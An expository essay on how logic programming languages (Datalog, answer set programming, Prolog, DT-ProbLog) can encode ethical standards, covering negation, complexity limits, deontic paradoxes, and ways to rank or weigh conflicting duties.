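Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, proposed a safe way to use `not`: apply it only to predicates whose meaning other rules have already fixed. A program is stratified if somebody can give every predicate a level, numbered from 0 upwards, so that in every rule

- the level of the conclusion is at least as high as the level of each plain condition, and
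- the level of the conclusion is strictly higher than the level of each condition under `not`.

This program has three rules and three facts:

```
defective(P) :- leaks(P).
releasable(P) :- tested(P), not defective(P).
withdraw(P) :- on_sale(P), not releasable(P).

leaks(app).   tested(app).   on_sale(app).
```

Level 0 can hold `defective` and the predicates in the facts, level 1 `releasable`, and level 2 `withdraw`. The computer finishes each level before starting the next.

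1. On level 0 it derives `defective(app)`.
2. On level 1 the condition `not defective(app)` fails, so it does not derive `releasable(app)`. No rule on a higher level can change that.
3. On level 2 the condition `not releasable(app)` therefore holds, and it derives `withdraw(app)`.

The firm should withdraw the app, but if we read the three rules as ordinary "if" statements, they also allow a second outcome, in which the app is both defective and releasable and may stay on sale. This outcome breaks no rule, but no rule gives any reason to call the app releasable. Apt and colleagues exclude it by requiring the intended model to be supported, meaning that every statement in it is a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold.

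They also proved that the model does not depend on how the programmer numbers the levels. If another programmer puts `defective` on level 1, `releasable` on level 4 and `withdraw` on level 9, the firm gets the same verdict. To test whether a program is stratified, one can draw an arrow from each predicate to every predicate in the conditions of its rules, and mark the arrows that lead to a predicate negated with `not`. The program is stratified if no loop of arrows contains a marked one.

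A stratified program can still contain a badly formed rule. Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, gives the usual definition of a safe rule, in which every variable in the conclusion or under a `not` also occurs in a plain condition. This rule is stratified but unsafe:

```
acceptable(P) :- not known_defect(P).
```

Nothing here limits what P can stand for. Suppose the firm's records list one defective product, a camera. Given a query for acceptable products, Prolog searches for any P with a known defect, finds the camera, and returns no acceptable products. Adding the condition `tested(P)` fixes this, but in Prolog it must come before the `not`, because Prolog evaluates conditions from left to right. The order doesn't matter in Datalog. Rules can also be safe without being stratified, so a programmer has to check for both.

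### Rules that negate each other

Suppose a researcher tells a manufacturer about a flaw in its electronic door lock. If the firm discloses the flaw, owners can protect themselves, but burglars will learn about it too. A programmer might write:

```
flaw.
disclose :- flaw, not delay.
delay :- flaw, not disclose.
```

This program cannot be divided into levels, because `disclose` and `delay` would each have to be above the other. Answer set programming (ASP) can handle it. An answer set is a set of conclusions that passes the following test.

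1. Guess a set, such as `flaw` and `disclose`.
2. Delete every rule with a `not` that the guess contradicts. Here the rule for `delay` goes, because it requires `not disclose`.
3. Remove the remaining `not` conditions, which leaves `disclose :- flaw`.
4. Derive everything that now follows. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set.

The guess passes, and by symmetry the set of `flaw` and `delay` passes too. The guess `flaw` alone fails because step 4 then produces both actions. The guess with both actions also fails because step 2 deletes both rules.

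Two answer sets mean that the standard does not settle the matter, so the program's recommendation depends on how people read it. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) distinguishes a sceptical reading, which accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every answer set, from a credulous one, which accepts it if it holds in at least one. On the sceptical reading, the firm must disclose or delay, but neither option in particular is required. On the credulous reading, each option is defensible. A report that said only "the program supports delay" would mislead the firm's directors by leaving out the other answer set.

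The distinction between sceptical and credulous reasoning is easy to get wrong. Ishay and Lee gave five language models, most of them from 2025, 200 sceptical and 200 credulous questions. On their own, the models averaged 59 per cent on the sceptical questions and 53 per cent on the credulous ones. When the models wrote ASP programs and ran a solver, the averages rose to 90.5 and 81 per cent.

ASP also has constraints, which are rules without a conclusion, and which exclude any answer set that meets their conditions. Suppose that the lock has no patch yet and that burglars have begun to exploit the flaw. The firm has a policy against disclosing an unpatched flaw and another against staying silent while customers are being robbed:

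```
no_patch.
burglaries.
:- disclose, no_patch.
:- delay, burglaries.
```

Each constraint removes one answer set, so none is left. The program with two answer sets represents a dilemma in the everyday sense, but it treats both options as acceptable. Philosophers often reserve "moral dilemma" for cases in which the agent does wrong whatever she chooses, and the program with no answer sets is closer to that.

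A program without answer sets may describe a tragic choice, or it may contain a programming mistake, such as the single rule `p :- not p`. The failure affects the whole program, so a conflict about the lock would also remove the verdict on an unrelated camera in the same file. A tool that checks only whether a conclusion holds in every answer set could then report that every conclusion holds, because there is no answer set in which one fails. People should therefore first check that an answer set exists and, if none does, remove the constraints one at a time to find the conflict.

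Firms can write circular policies without noticing. In Thapa's example, a policy approves eligible applications unless something blocks them. High risk blocks an application unless it has been cleared, and an audit clears an application unless something blocks it. So an eligible, high-risk, audited application is blocked if it is not cleared and cleared if it is not blocked. Under ASP, the policy has two answer sets for this application, and only one approves it.

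Thapa instead uses the well-founded semantics, which gives every program exactly one model but lets a statement be undefined as well as true or false. Approval comes out undefined, even though no fact is missing. Thapa then looks for changes in the facts that would settle the answer. A separate clearance or the removal of the high-risk label would lead to approval, and a recorded violation would lead to refusal. Staff then know what to look into, but rewriting the policy would probably be better.

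### What stratified programs cannot express

Moral arguments often consist of objections and replies. Someone objects to a school's purchase of a chatbot because the product collects pupils' data. The school replies that the parents consented. A parent answers that the consent form did not mention the data. One rule can work out which arguments survive:

```
defeated(X) :- attacks(Y, X), not defeated(Y).
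```

Nobody has answered the point about the form, so it stands and defeats the reply about consent. The original objection therefore survives. *Games and Argumentation* (Ludäscher and Xia, 2023) points out that this rule matches one from the study of games, where a position is won if there is a move from it to a position that is not won for the opponent. The two rules differ only in their predicate names and the direction of the arrows.

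The rule is not stratified, because `defeated` depends on its own negation. Stratification depends only on the rules, so this holds even if the actual objections form a simple chain and the program has exactly one answer set. If three arguments each attack the next in a ring, the program has no answer set, and the well-founded semantics leaves all three undecided.

*The expressive power of stratified logic programs* (Phokion Kolaitis, 1991) shows that stratified programs are only as powerful as the existential part of fixpoint logic (first-order logic with recursion added). In particular, no stratified Datalog program finds the won positions in every finite game, and so none finds the defeated arguments in every finite debate. Chandra and Harel had published a result in 1985 that stratified programs over finite data can express everything in fixpoint logic, but Kolaitis found a gap in the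 proof, and Elias Dahlhaus showed in 1987 that the result was false.

The University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 12* (2025) sketches why. To win a game, a player needs some move such that, for every reply, there is some further move, and so on. Each level of a stratified program allows only a limited number of switches between "some" and "every". For any such program, one can build two games for which it gives the same answer, although the first player wins only one of them.

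According to the same lecture, this limit disappears if the number of moves from each position has a fixed maximum, or if the data put all the objects in order. On ordered data, stratified Datalog can express every query that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. A firm that numbers its objections can therefore avoid the limit in principle, though the program might be hard to read.

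Changing the rule language also helps. *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)* (2025) shows that stratified rules in PDDL, a language for planning problems, can express everything that fixpoint logic can. The conditions of these rules may contain "for all". *Logica-TGD* (2025) solves the game with such a condition, under which a move wins if every reply leaves another winning move. *The Power of Negation in Higher-Order Datalog* (2025) shows that when predicates can take other predicates as arguments, stratified programs are as expressive as unstratified ones under the well-founded semantics. Kolaitis's theorem is therefore about one form of rule and is not evidence that ethics resists formalisation.

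Counting may be a bigger problem. The Washington lecture shows that stratified Datalog cannot determine whether an unordered collection has an even number of members. The same method shows that it cannot determine whether more people gain than lose from a decision, which a consequentialist may well want to know. ASP systems and Prolog have built-in counting and arithmetic for this.

### How long an answer takes

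*Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, surveys how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem. If the rules stay fixed while the facts increase, Datalog needs only polynomial time, with or without stratified negation. If the rules can grow too, the problem is complete for exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in that time. This is largely because the number of possible instances of a rule grows exponentially with its number of variables. With 1,000 people on file, a rule with three variables has a billion possible instances, and one with ten has 10³⁰. An ethical standard usually has fixed rules with few variables, so this should seldom be a problem.

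Finding an answer set is harder. Even for programs without variables, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer set quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Thirty independent choices like the one between disclosure and delay give 2³⁰ answer sets, more than a billion. Finding one of them is easy, but if constraints link the choices, a solver may have to search through many combinations. Good solvers often avoid most of this search, but they cannot guarantee it. Diagnosing circular policies is also hard. Thapa proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of changes is enough to settle an undefined answer.

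Function symbols can remove the guarantee of an answer altogether. Suppose a consequentialist writes that an event is harmful if the event it leads to is harmful:

```
harmful(E) :- harmful(next(E)).
```

To find out whether a launch is harmful, Prolog checks `next(launch)`, then `next(next(launch))`, and so on without end. A smarter program could detect this loop, but none can detect every such loop. As Dantsin and colleagues explain, four rules with function symbols are enough to define addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A program can then encode the question of whether an equation such as x³ + y³ = z³ + 7 has a whole-number solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can answer every such question. It is therefore undecidable in general whether a conclusion follows from a program with unrestricted function symbols.

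A systematic search will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may never end if none does. This is a problem for ethical rules with exceptions, because `not harmful(launch)` succeeds only after the search for a derivation of `harmful(launch)` has ended without finding one. The usual remedy is to set a time horizon, such as twelve monthly steps after the launch, which makes the list of events finite.

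| Language | What it adds for ethics | Models or answer sets | Cost with fixed rules and growing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog without negation | chains of responsibility or cause | one | polynomial time |
| Stratified Datalog | defaults and exceptions | one | polynomial time |
| ASP without function symbols | open choices and absolute prohibitions | none, one or several | NP-complete to decide whether one exists |
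| Prolog with unrestricted function symbols | unlimited sequences of events | one if stratified | no guarantee of an answer |

### Two events that each cause the other

Prolog can also run for ever on a program with no function symbols. Suppose that complaints about a product lead to bad press and that bad press leads to more complaints:

```
complaints :- bad_press.
bad_press :- complaints.
launch :- not complaints.
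```

The program is stratified, with `launch` on level 1 and the other predicates on level 0. No fact triggers `complaints` or `bad_press`, so both are false in the intended model and the program recommends the launch. But when given the query `launch`, standard Prolog tries to derive `complaints`, which requires `bad_press`, which requires `complaints` again, and it loops until it runs out of memory.

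Apt and colleagues noticed the same problem with the rule that X is married to Y if Y is married to X. They designed an interpreter that always finds the intended model of a stratified program without function symbols. Datalog and ASP systems handle such loops correctly, and several versions of Prolog now offer "tabling", which detects the repetition by recording the queries in progress, though a programmer has to switch it on. Without tabling, Prolog may never return an answer even when a stratified program has a clear meaning, and this doesn't mean that the answer is "no".

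### "Ought" as an operator and as a predicate

All these languages treat `ought` like any other word. Deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright founded in its modern form in 1951, instead has special operators for obligation and permission. In the standard version, O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case, and *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. It also holds that if *p* ought to be the case and *q* follows from *p*, then *q* ought to be the case, and that *p* and its opposite can never both be obligatory.

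These principles cause trouble when somebody has already broken a duty. Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, and it applies to the leaking app as follows:

1. The firm ought to fix the leak.
2. It ought to be that, if the firm fixes the leak, it does not send customers a warning, which would only alarm them.
3. If the firm does not fix the leak, it ought to send a warning.
4. The firm does not fix the leak.

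All four statements could be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that the firm ought not to send a warning, and the last two imply that it ought to. The logic does not allow both, so it treats the four statements as contradictory. Deontic logicians have proposed many fixes, often by adding an operator for what one ought to do *given* some condition.

A logic program avoids the contradiction:

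```
ought(fix).
ought(stay_silent) :- done(fix).
ought(warn) :- not done(fix).
```

If the firm has not fixed the leak, the program derives that the firm ought to fix it and ought to warn customers, which is what most people would say. The program avoids the contradiction only because it contains no principles about obligation. If the legal department adds the fact `ought(stay_silent)`, the program will derive that the firm ought to warn its customers and ought to stay silent, without flagging a conflict. It also won't infer from `ought(fix_and_document)` that the firm ought to document the fix, because it treats `fix_and_document` as a single name.

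Programmers put back the principles they need by hand. In ASP, a fact can record that two actions are opposites, and a constraint can forbid both from being obligatory:

```
opposite(warn, stay_silent).
:- ought(A), ought(B), opposite(A, B).
```

The conflict with the legal department then leaves the program without an answer set, and somebody has to deal with it. The rules also fail to show that a warning is only second best. To record this, a programmer can replace the rule for `ought(warn)` with two others:

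```
violated(D) :- ought(D), not done(D).
ought(warn) :- violated(fix).
```

The program now records two violations for a firm that neither fixes the leak nor warns anyone. A firm that warns its customers but doesn't fix the leak still has one violation on record.

The rule `permitted(A) :- not forbidden(A)` permits any action that the program cannot show to be forbidden, just as `not known_defect(P)` let the program treat a lack of known defects as freedom from defects. Practices that did not exist when the programmer wrote the rules are therefore permitted by default. If the standard requires a regulator's licence, the programmer should enter the permission as a fact instead of using this rule.

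### Limits of language, time and knowledge

The computational difficulties discussed so far come from the languages. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) examines how hard the moral theories themselves are to follow. He analyses problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and finds that most are intractable, meaning that no method solves them in polynomial time, especially if the agent has to satisfy the theory perfectly. For consequentialists, the difficulty comes from the number of possible plans and uncertainty about their effects. For deontologists, it comes from general rules, other people's strategies and logic itself, and for virtue ethicists, it comes from learning. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

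Stenseke introduces the idea with a salad bar. If ingredients can taste good separately but awful together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients and one second for each salad, this takes about 34 years. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (He prints "37 billion years" for the last figure, but that is the time at one salad a second.) A firm that must choose among 60 optional safeguards, some of which interfere with each other, has the same problem.

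Stenseke's conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". His results mostly concern the worst case, and he accepts that an agent can settle for a choice that is good enough. Judging a decision may also be easier than making one. To check whether a firm broke a rule against lying, a program needs only the rule and the facts about what the firm said. This advantage disappears if the standard requires the *best* available option, because the program then has to compare the firm's choice with all the others. Stenseke suggests that complexity could limit what a theory can reasonably expect of people, which seems right, since it would be odd to blame a board for missing the best of 2⁶⁰ combinations.

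When a program gives no usable verdict, the remedy depends on the reason. If the language cannot express the standard, the programmer can switch to one that can. For example, plain stratified rules cannot compare the number of people who gain with the number who lose, so the programmer can use a language with counting. If the program is correct but too slow, the firm can use a faster computer, consider fewer options or accept a good solution instead of the best one. If the problem is undecidable, a faster computer will not help, and the problem needs a restriction such as a time horizon.

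A better language or a faster computer will not help if people do not know what the standard should require. In the case of the door lock, a solver can show in a fraction of a second that the two policies conflict, but not whether the firm should give up its rule against disclosing unpatched flaws or its rule against silence during burglaries. Some philosophers doubt that virtue can be put into rules, and if they are right, much of what a virtuous director would notice cannot be written as rules either. A programmer can always make the program return a verdict by deleting one of the constraints, but that is a moral decision, and someone responsible for the lock should make it.

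## Writing exceptions, priorities and trade-offs between duties

The directors of the lock company could settle their conflict by deciding that stopping burglaries matters more than keeping an unpatched flaw secret. Their programmer could then record the decision as an exception, a priority or a set of numerical weights. Under an exception, the firm would keep unpatched flaws secret unless burglars already use them. A priority would rank the duty to warn customers above the duty of secrecy, and the computer would apply the ranking wherever the two conflict. With numerical weights, each breach of a duty carries a penalty, and the firm takes the option with the lowest total.

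All of these lead to disclosure in the lock case. They can give different results when there are more duties, or when several small breaches are weighed against one large one.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Lanzarone and Gobbo give the example that hurting people is wrong, except in self-defence, unless the defence is out of proportion. Their program applies this pattern to five agents, three of whom injure somebody and two of whom lie. With some of the names shortened, its two rules are:

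```
wrong(Agent) :- does(Agent, Act), causes(Act, Effect),
                bad(Effect), not excused(Agent, Act).
excused(Agent, Act) :- reacts_to(Agent, Cause),
                       acceptable_motive(Cause, Motive),
                       not disproportioned(Motive, Cause).
```

According to the program's facts, injuring and lying both cause damage, and damage is bad. Each agent has therefore behaved wrongly unless the second rule makes an exception. Three more facts bear on who gets one:

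```
acceptable_motive(attack, self_defence).
acceptable_motive(friend_falsely_accused, saving_friend).
disproportioned(self_defence, insult).
```

Working through the program by hand gives these results:

| Agent | Act | In reaction to | Acceptable motivation found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | injures | a gentle invitation | none | wrong |
| 2 | injures | a physical attack | violent self-defence | not wrong |
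| 3 | injures | an insult | none | wrong |
| 4 | lies | a valid accusation | none | wrong |
| 5 | lies | a false accusation against a friend | saving the friend's life | not wrong |

The verdicts match the ones Lanzarone and Gobbo report, but their explanation for agent 3 does not fit the program. They call agent 3 an exception to an exception, meaning that self-defence would have been an excuse if the violence had been proportionate. But the program contains no fact of the form `acceptable_motive(insult, Motive)`, so the exception rule fails at its second condition and Prolog never evaluates `disproportioned`. Agent 3 is in the wrong for the same reason as agent 1, who injured somebody over a gentle invitation. If we delete the fact about disproportion, all five verdicts stay the same.

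One extra fact repairs this:

```
acceptable_motive(insult, self_defence).
```

Now the second condition holds for agent 3 and the third fails, because the violence was disproportionate. Agent 3 is still in the wrong, but if we delete the fact about disproportion this time, the verdict changes. (`possible_motive` would be a better name for the predicate, since the program may go on to reject the motive.)

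The exception rule has another fault. `Act` appears in its conclusion but in none of its conditions, so an agent with an excuse for one act has an excuse for every act. Suppose agent 2, the victim of the physical attack, also lies to a customer. With the fact `does(agent_2, lying)` added, the program still finds no wrong behaviour, because the attack excuses the lie too. An ASP solver would reject this rule as unsafe, but Prolog runs it without complaint. The repair is to mention the action in the conditions and the facts:

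```
excused(Agent, Act) :- reacts_to(Agent, Act, Cause),
                       acceptable_motive(Act, Cause, Motive),
                       not disproportioned(Motive, Cause).

reacts_to(agent_2, injuring, attack).
reacts_to(agent_3, injuring, insult).
acceptable_motive(injuring, attack, self_defence).
acceptable_motive(injuring, insult, self_defence).
```

The facts for the other agents change in the same way. Agent 2 now has an excuse for the injury but not for the lie. The program still doesn't check why anybody acted. Agent 5 would escape blame even after lying for money, because the facts connect the accusation with a good motivation but don't include agent 5's own motivation.

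Explicit exceptions are a good choice when the source already lists them, as statutes usually do. Readers can see each exception and object to it. Explicit exceptions become unwieldy when many duties can conflict, since eight duties form 28 pairs and each pair may need its own exception.

### Ranking the duties

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) doesn't use written exceptions. Drechsler and Plump want AI systems to learn and act under ethical properties that a computer can check, but their method of comparing options would also work for a company's decisions. Each property has a priority number, and some properties are "hard". Someone must state which properties each option violates. The computer then compares two options as follows.

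1. If only one of them violates a hard property, the other wins.
2. Otherwise, it counts each option's violations at the highest priority level. The option with fewer violations wins.
3. If the counts are equal, it moves down to the next level and counts again.
4. If they are equal at every level, it reports that the standard does not decide.

In their main example, an attacker asks where somebody is, much like the case Kant and Constant disagreed about. A truthful answer violates protection of life, which has priority 100. A false answer violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The options differ at level 100, so the false answer is preferable, even though no rule says that people may lie to save a life. The lie is still recorded as a violation, whereas Lanzarone and Gobbo's program reports only that agent 5 did nothing wrong. A firm may want such a record because it may owe an explanation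 to somebody it was right to mislead.

Drechsler and Plump wrote their program in C, but ASP can express the same ranking through weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a cost. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses them for obligations that can give way to others. The attacker's question takes four lines:

```
tell_truth :- not mislead.
mislead :- not tell_truth.
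:~ tell_truth. [1@100, life]
:~ mislead. [1@50, truthfulness]
```

The first two lines produce one answer set for each option. The sign `:~` introduces a weak constraint, and `1@100` means a penalty of 1 at level 100. The solver minimises the penalty at the highest level first, so it selects the answer set with `mislead`. *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (2026) sets out a syntax in which further terms, such as `life`, can follow the level. These terms matter because a solver counts two penalties with the same weight, level and terms only once.

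One violation at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. Suppose a maker of electric bicycles learns that a battery can catch fire. It could send owners a polite email, but some would ignore it and suffer burns. Or it could switch the bicycles off against the owners' wishes, frighten them with an exaggerated story, lie about the cause, track their locations and break its promise of a free replacement. In Drechsler and Plump's illustrative ranking, the email violates avoidance of serious harm (level 90). The other plan violates autonomy (70), non-manipulation (60), truthfulness (50), privacy (40) and commitments (30). The second plan is preferred despite its five violations, because only the email violates a duty at level 90.

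If somebody added up the priority numbers, the email would cost 90 and the other plan 250, and the email would win. Drechsler and Plump say that the numbers give only an order, so 100 is not "twice as valuable" as 50. Costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would reproduce the ranking by addition if each property could be violated only once, because each cost exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. (The firm should of course do neither of these things and recall the batteries honestly, but the method compares only the options that somebody has entered.)

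The top properties need narrow definitions because nothing at a lower level can compensate for violating them. Drechsler and Plump limit protection of life to cases of "substantial" danger. If any danger counted, a firm could never sell a ladder, because not selling it would always be slightly safer.

A more serious problem is that a property is either violated or not, however many people are affected. An option that endangers a thousand lives gets one violation at level 100, and so does an option that endangers one. If the options are otherwise equal but the second also discloses private information, the computer will choose to endanger the thousand. In ASP, a programmer can avoid this by counting people:

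```
:~ choose(A), endangers(A, Person). [1@100, Person]
```

Each endangered person now adds 1 to the cost at level 100.

Hard properties can also lead to surprising verdicts. Drechsler and Plump treat non-discrimination as hard but not protection of life, so a discriminatory option loses even to one that endangers lives. In their own example, the discriminatory option only avoids a minor inconvenience. Suppose, though, that a flood-warning app works in only one language, and the standard counts this as discrimination. The program would rank delaying the launch above releasing the app, even if people drowned in the meantime. A programmer should consider what a property could override before making it hard.

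The order of the levels is also a moral position. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for language-model agents, bases its ranking on Lawrence Becker's book *A New Stoicism* and places physical safety at 3500, below legal norms at 5000 and even prudential norms at 4500. A regulator of medical devices probably wouldn't defend this order, though a Stoic might.

Ranking duties works best when there are many of them, and when people agree on their order and would not trade a higher duty for any amount of a lower one.

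### Adding up costs

People often think that several small considerations can outweigh a large one. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) describe Max, whose distant relative is getting married at an inconvenient time. He would not go to the wedding to see one of his two favourite aunts, but he would go to see both.

No ranking of the three reasons gives this result. If inconvenience ranks above seeing an aunt, Max stays at home however many aunts are going. If it ranks below, he goes even if only one aunt is going. If they rank equally, one aunt produces a tie. Weights give the result if, for example, the inconvenience counts for 3 and each aunt for 2, because two aunts then outweigh the inconvenience but one does not.

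Van Otterlo puts weights into a logic program with DT-ProbLog, a relative of Prolog that adds probabilities and utilities. A self-driving car must either hit a wall, which kills its passenger, or drive on and kill whoever is in front. With some names changed and the lines reordered, the central part of his program looks like this:

```
?::hit_wall; ?::drive_on.
run_over(X) :- drive_on, in_front(X).
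utility(run_over(X), -20) :- baby(X).
utility(run_over(X), -10) :- pedestrian(X).
utility(run_over(X), 0) :- trash_can(X).
utility(hit_wall, -30).
```

The sign `?::` marks an option that the computer may choose. A baby, three pedestrians and a trash can are in front of the car. Hitting the wall has a utility of −30, and driving on has a utility of −50 (−20 for the baby, −10 for each pedestrian and 0 for the trash can), so the car hits the wall.

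If we change the passenger's number to −40, the car still hits the wall. At −50 the options tie, and at −51 the car drives on. The verdict therefore holds as long as the passenger counts for less than five pedestrians. If we vary the number for a pedestrian instead, the verdict changes when each counts for less than 3⅓. At −3 each, driving on has a utility of −29.

The value assigned to the baby's death makes no difference as long as it is negative. The three pedestrians already add up to −30, so any further loss favours the wall. Anyone who uses weights should test them this way, because few people can say whether a passenger is worth 30 or 35, but many have a view on whether one passenger should count for more than five pedestrians.

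Van Otterlo cites a study in which people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred a car for themselves that protects its passengers at all costs. "At all costs" expresses a priority, since a large enough crowd would outweigh any fixed weight given to the passenger's life. If a manufacturer lets customers choose that weight, they will probably choose a high one.

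### Doubt about what is right

Sometimes the programmer does not know which acts are ethical. Van Otterlo treats this like any other uncertain fact and gives it a probability. In a deliberately silly problem from Stuart Armstrong, an agent thinks the ethical act is equally likely to be baking a cake or killing three people. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask first and then do whichever is right.

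- Baking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Killing has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- Asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The agent asks because asking is worth 0.5 more than the best act without asking. The method therefore gives a reason to consult somebody before acting, and it measures how much the consultation is worth.

If the penalty for asking is above 0.5, the agent kills three people with only an even chance that killing is right. Van Otterlo finds a similar result in a version with seven potential victims, where killing becomes the best choice once the penalty for asking reaches 20. This happens because the program's utilities include no penalty for killing people when it is wrong. In the three-person version, any penalty above 2 for wrongful killing would make baking a better choice than killing. A programmer who uses this method needs to enter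 a penalty for each way of being wrong as well as a reward for being right.

In another of his examples, which is closer to an ordinary business decision, a robot must fetch a valuable object from a room that may be on fire. It does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Taking the short route has a value of 5.625, taking the long route 5.6, and asking the owner 7.675. The values of the two routes are so close that raising the chance of fire damage on the short route from 0.70 to 0.71 reverses their order. Asking is still best by a wide margin, so the firm can rely on that advice even if its estimates are rough.

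Some of the numbers in these programs can come from data. In van Otterlo's archive program, a researcher called Carol gets to publish an important document first because she has a large social network. After he fits the probabilities to about a dozen records of who had made an impact, Dan, who has a strong publication record, gets to publish first instead. The data changed the estimate of who would make an impact, but not the assumption, which van Otterlo had written into the program, that the choice should depend on impact.

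### The objection to a single scale

Using weights means measuring everything on one scale. Van Otterlo acknowledges that his car program has to compare the values of different victims directly, and he leaves open whether one metric can measure all the outcomes that matter to a profession. Nair and Horty discuss Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between fighting for the Free French and caring for his mother. His reasons seem to come from separate sources of value, and it is hard to believe that some amount of patriotism is equal in value to his mother.

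Defenders of weights can reply that people must choose anyway, and their choices imply weights even if nobody writes them down. A car that hits the wall gives the passenger less weight than five pedestrians, even if its designers never thought about it. Writing down the numbers at least lets others object to them. There is also some evidence that people compare all deaths on a single scale. They seemed to do so in one experiment on driving dilemmas that van Otterlo cites, although time pressure affected their consistency.

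This reply seems strong when the options involve losing different amounts of the same thing, such as lives or money. It is weaker for Sartre's student. If he joins the Free French, we learn which reason he acted on, but not whether he measured it against the other.

Adding weights can also go wrong when reasons interact. Nair and Horty imagine two symptoms that are each a reason to give a certain drug but together suggest a third disease, for which the drug is inappropriate. A program that added the two reasons would recommend the drug more strongly than it would for either symptom alone. An explicit exception handles this case better than any weight.

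Programmers can combine the methods. In ASP, for example, a constraint without exceptions can forbid illegal options, while one weak constraint counts endangered people at level 100 and another counts leaked records at level 40. The program would then rank a legal option that endangers fewer people above one that endangers more, however many records each leaks. If two options endangered equally many people, it would rank leaking ten records above leaking ten thousand.

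### Reasons that nobody has ranked

For any two duties, Drechsler and Plump's levels either rank one above the other or treat them as equal. The philosopher John Horty has developed a logic in which two reasons can also be unranked. It represents reasons as default rules, which lead from a fact to a conclusion unless something defeats them. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default leads to the conclusion that he is a pacifist and the other to the conclusion that he is not. The logic reaches a single conclusion if one default has priority.

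*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses Horty's logic to guide a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push anybody off. Sometimes the robot can reach the drowning person only by pushing someone off the bridge.

The logic looks for a set of rules that the robot can consistently act on. Given such a set, a rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

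- It is triggered, meaning that its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions already accepted.
- It is not conflicted, meaning that the facts and accepted conclusions do not contradict its own conclusion.
- It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered rule with higher priority leads to the opposite conclusion.

A set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set. Suppose one rule requires a robot to rescue one person and another requires it to spare a second person, but the robot cannot do both. If neither rule has priority, there are two acceptable sets, each containing one of the rules. If the rescue rule has priority, it defeats the other rule, and only the set containing the rescue rule is acceptable.

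When two sets are acceptable, Dargasz's robot picks one at random so that it does not stand still while somebody drowns. Drechsler and Plump think an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty. Both may be right about their own cases, because a robot on a bridge has to act quickly, whereas a board assessing a product has time to discuss a tie.

The robot learns its priorities from corrections. When a "moral judge" says that the robot should have acted on some reason, the robot adds the corresponding rule and ranks it above the rules it had followed. This helps people who cannot list all their priorities in advance. However, two contradictory corrections would rank each rule above the other, and the published update procedure has no step to catch this.

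A later paper that Dargasz co-wrote, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to an imaginary therapy chatbot. The chatbot starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranking rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The privacy rule stops the chatbot from revealing the patient's location, so it does nothing. An overseer objects, and the chatbot acquires a rule, ranked above privacy, to report foreseeable harm.

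The patient then sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. The reporting rule and the rule about wishes both rank above privacy, but neither ranks above the other. The logic therefore permits the chatbot either to report the danger or to respect the request. Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the chatbot's decision-making module, which can estimate how serious the risk is. That module seems the wrong place for the most important decision in the example, because it may be a neural network whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Pausing for a human to decide would be better if there is time.

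Horty's approach also lets people reason about the priorities themselves. A rule could give confidentiality priority over convenience in a hospital but not in a shoe shop. The approach can represent undercutting, in which a fact removes a reason without being a reason for the opposite. For example, if a firm learns that a laboratory invented its test results, the results no longer support a launch, but the fraud doesn't show that the product is dangerous. An ordinary logic program can express this with `not`, as in `supports_launch(T) :- passed(T), not invented(T)`, but priority levels and weights alone cannot.

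### How badly two principles conflict

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) measures how severely ethical principles conflict. In its example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. Acting for the patient's good supports giving the medication, while respecting autonomy supports not giving it. Each conclusion attacks the principle behind the other.

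Only the facts have weights, not the principles. The risk of going without the medication has a weight of 7 out of 10, and the patient's reluctance has a weight of 9. An argument is as strong as its weakest weighted fact, so both attacks have a strength of 7. The user can set an "inconsistency budget", which lets the program ignore attacks up to a certain strength. With a budget of 0, there are two solutions, each of which gives up one principle. A budget of 7 adds a third solution that keeps both principles.

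The figure of 7 measures how much conflict the user must overlook to keep both principles, which none of the earlier methods expresses. But the third solution is not much use as a guide to action, since it supports both giving and withholding the medication. Baldi and colleagues suggest comparing the weights of the two actions, 7 for giving and 9 for withholding, which they read as a slight recommendation to withhold. This comparison assumes that a point of risk matters exactly as much as a point of reluctance, so it gives the principles equal weights that nobody has defended.

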